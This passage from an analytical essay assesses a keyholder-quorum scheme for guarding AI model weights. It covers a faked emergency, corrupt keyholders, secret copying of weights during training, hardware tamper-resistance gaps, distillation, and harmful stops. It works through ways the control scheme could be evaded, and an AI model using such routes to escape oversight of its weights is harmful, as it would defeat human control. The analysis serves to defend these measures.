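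The design therefore has no good way to handle three determined holdouts. A contract could require keyholders to give written reasons for refusing, and could send disputes over new versions, but not refusals to export, to the adjudicator. This would help with some disputes, but a new version can be dangerous too, and an adjudicator may know less about the model than the keyholders who refused.

### A chief executive declares an emergency

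Suppose a chief executive who wants to get rid of the quorum cuts the power to both sites and declares an emergency. If too few keyholders answer, the duty officers can restart the last approved version for seven days, and the public notice discloses the restart. Company staff could already run that version, so the chief executive gains no extra access and has little reason to fake an emergency.

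To export the weights or change the rules, the chief executive still needs five approvals. The two keyholders who work for the company may obey orders, so the other three approvals would have to come from the five outsiders. At the invented 2% rate, the chance that at least three of those five are corrupt is about 1 in 13,000. That is far higher than 1 in 15 million, but still small if the chief executive cannot threaten or bribe the honest outsiders. Dismissing the company's own keyholders would not help, because the modules would keep using the old list until five keyholders approved a new one.

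The chief executive has better options outside the design. Engineers could copy the weights during training, before anyone seals them in a module. The company could also obey every rule for the current model and never put the next one under the quorum, which would leave the keyholders with no power over it.

Assigning different stages of training to separate teams would make secret copying harder. A contract with outsiders, such as a government or a large customer, could require the developer to place each new model under the quorum before using it. Forethought expects government oversight and technically enforced terms of service to be harder to escape, because a company's leader cannot remove them single-handedly. Even then, the quorum protects the weights but does not protect the public from every use of them, since a chief executive could misuse an approved model without exporting it.

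### Weaknesses in the hardware

Most of these results rely on modules that nobody can buy yet. *AI Security Priorities* reports estimates of 18 months to four years for developing tamper resistance against governments. If a thief had a 0.1% chance of breaking into a finished module, the probability of theft would be about 15,000 times the 5-of-7 figure, and adding keyholders would not reduce it.

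The proposed module is also designed mainly for answering requests. Training, fine-tuning and some research into how a model works require more access, so readable weights would still exist on other machines. Even without the weights, a competitor can train an imitation on a model's answers, a technique called distillation. Limits on what the model returns can slow distillation, but they may make the model less useful to honest customers.

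### When a stop does harm

The design lets two people stop the model but requires five to release it, because a stop is usually reversible. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a rocket launch, where a single controller can hold the countdown by saying "no-go". They also cite Toyota's factories, where any worker can stop the production line without being punished.

Delaying a rocket launch usually hurts no one, but stopping a model that hospitals and network defenders use every day could cause harm. A stop could deprive defenders of their tools, as the June 2026 suspension did, and if it began during a cyberattack, restarting the model later would not undo the damage.

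Two corrupt keyholders could cause such a stop on purpose or threaten one to get money. At the 2% rate, the chance that at least two of the seven are corrupt is 0.79%, or 1 in 127. A 72-hour stop could put up to $380 million of revenue at risk for a company of Anthropic's size. Four of the other five keyholders can end the stop early, but if each has a 20% chance of being out of reach, four will be available at short notice only about three times in four. Six keyholders working in pairs could impose three stops in a month, totaling nine days.

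Requiring three keyholders for a stop would make deliberate abuse about 30 times less likely, but two people who found a real danger could not act until they persuaded a third. The 72-hour expiry has a similar drawback, because a justified stop will lapse if the majority is complacent or captured. Whether an abusive stop or a failure to stop is worse depends on the model. Two keyholders seem enough for a new model with few users, and three would be better once essential services depend on it.

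A narrower stop would do less harm under either rule. Keyholders could block only new customers or a dangerous type of request, and leave hospitals connected. Developers can also keep an older model ready for essential users.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want every stop to have been used, or tested under independent observation. With two sites, the developer can test a stop at one while the other serves customers. A test would also show how long the keyholders take to answer, which is a guess in most of these calculations.
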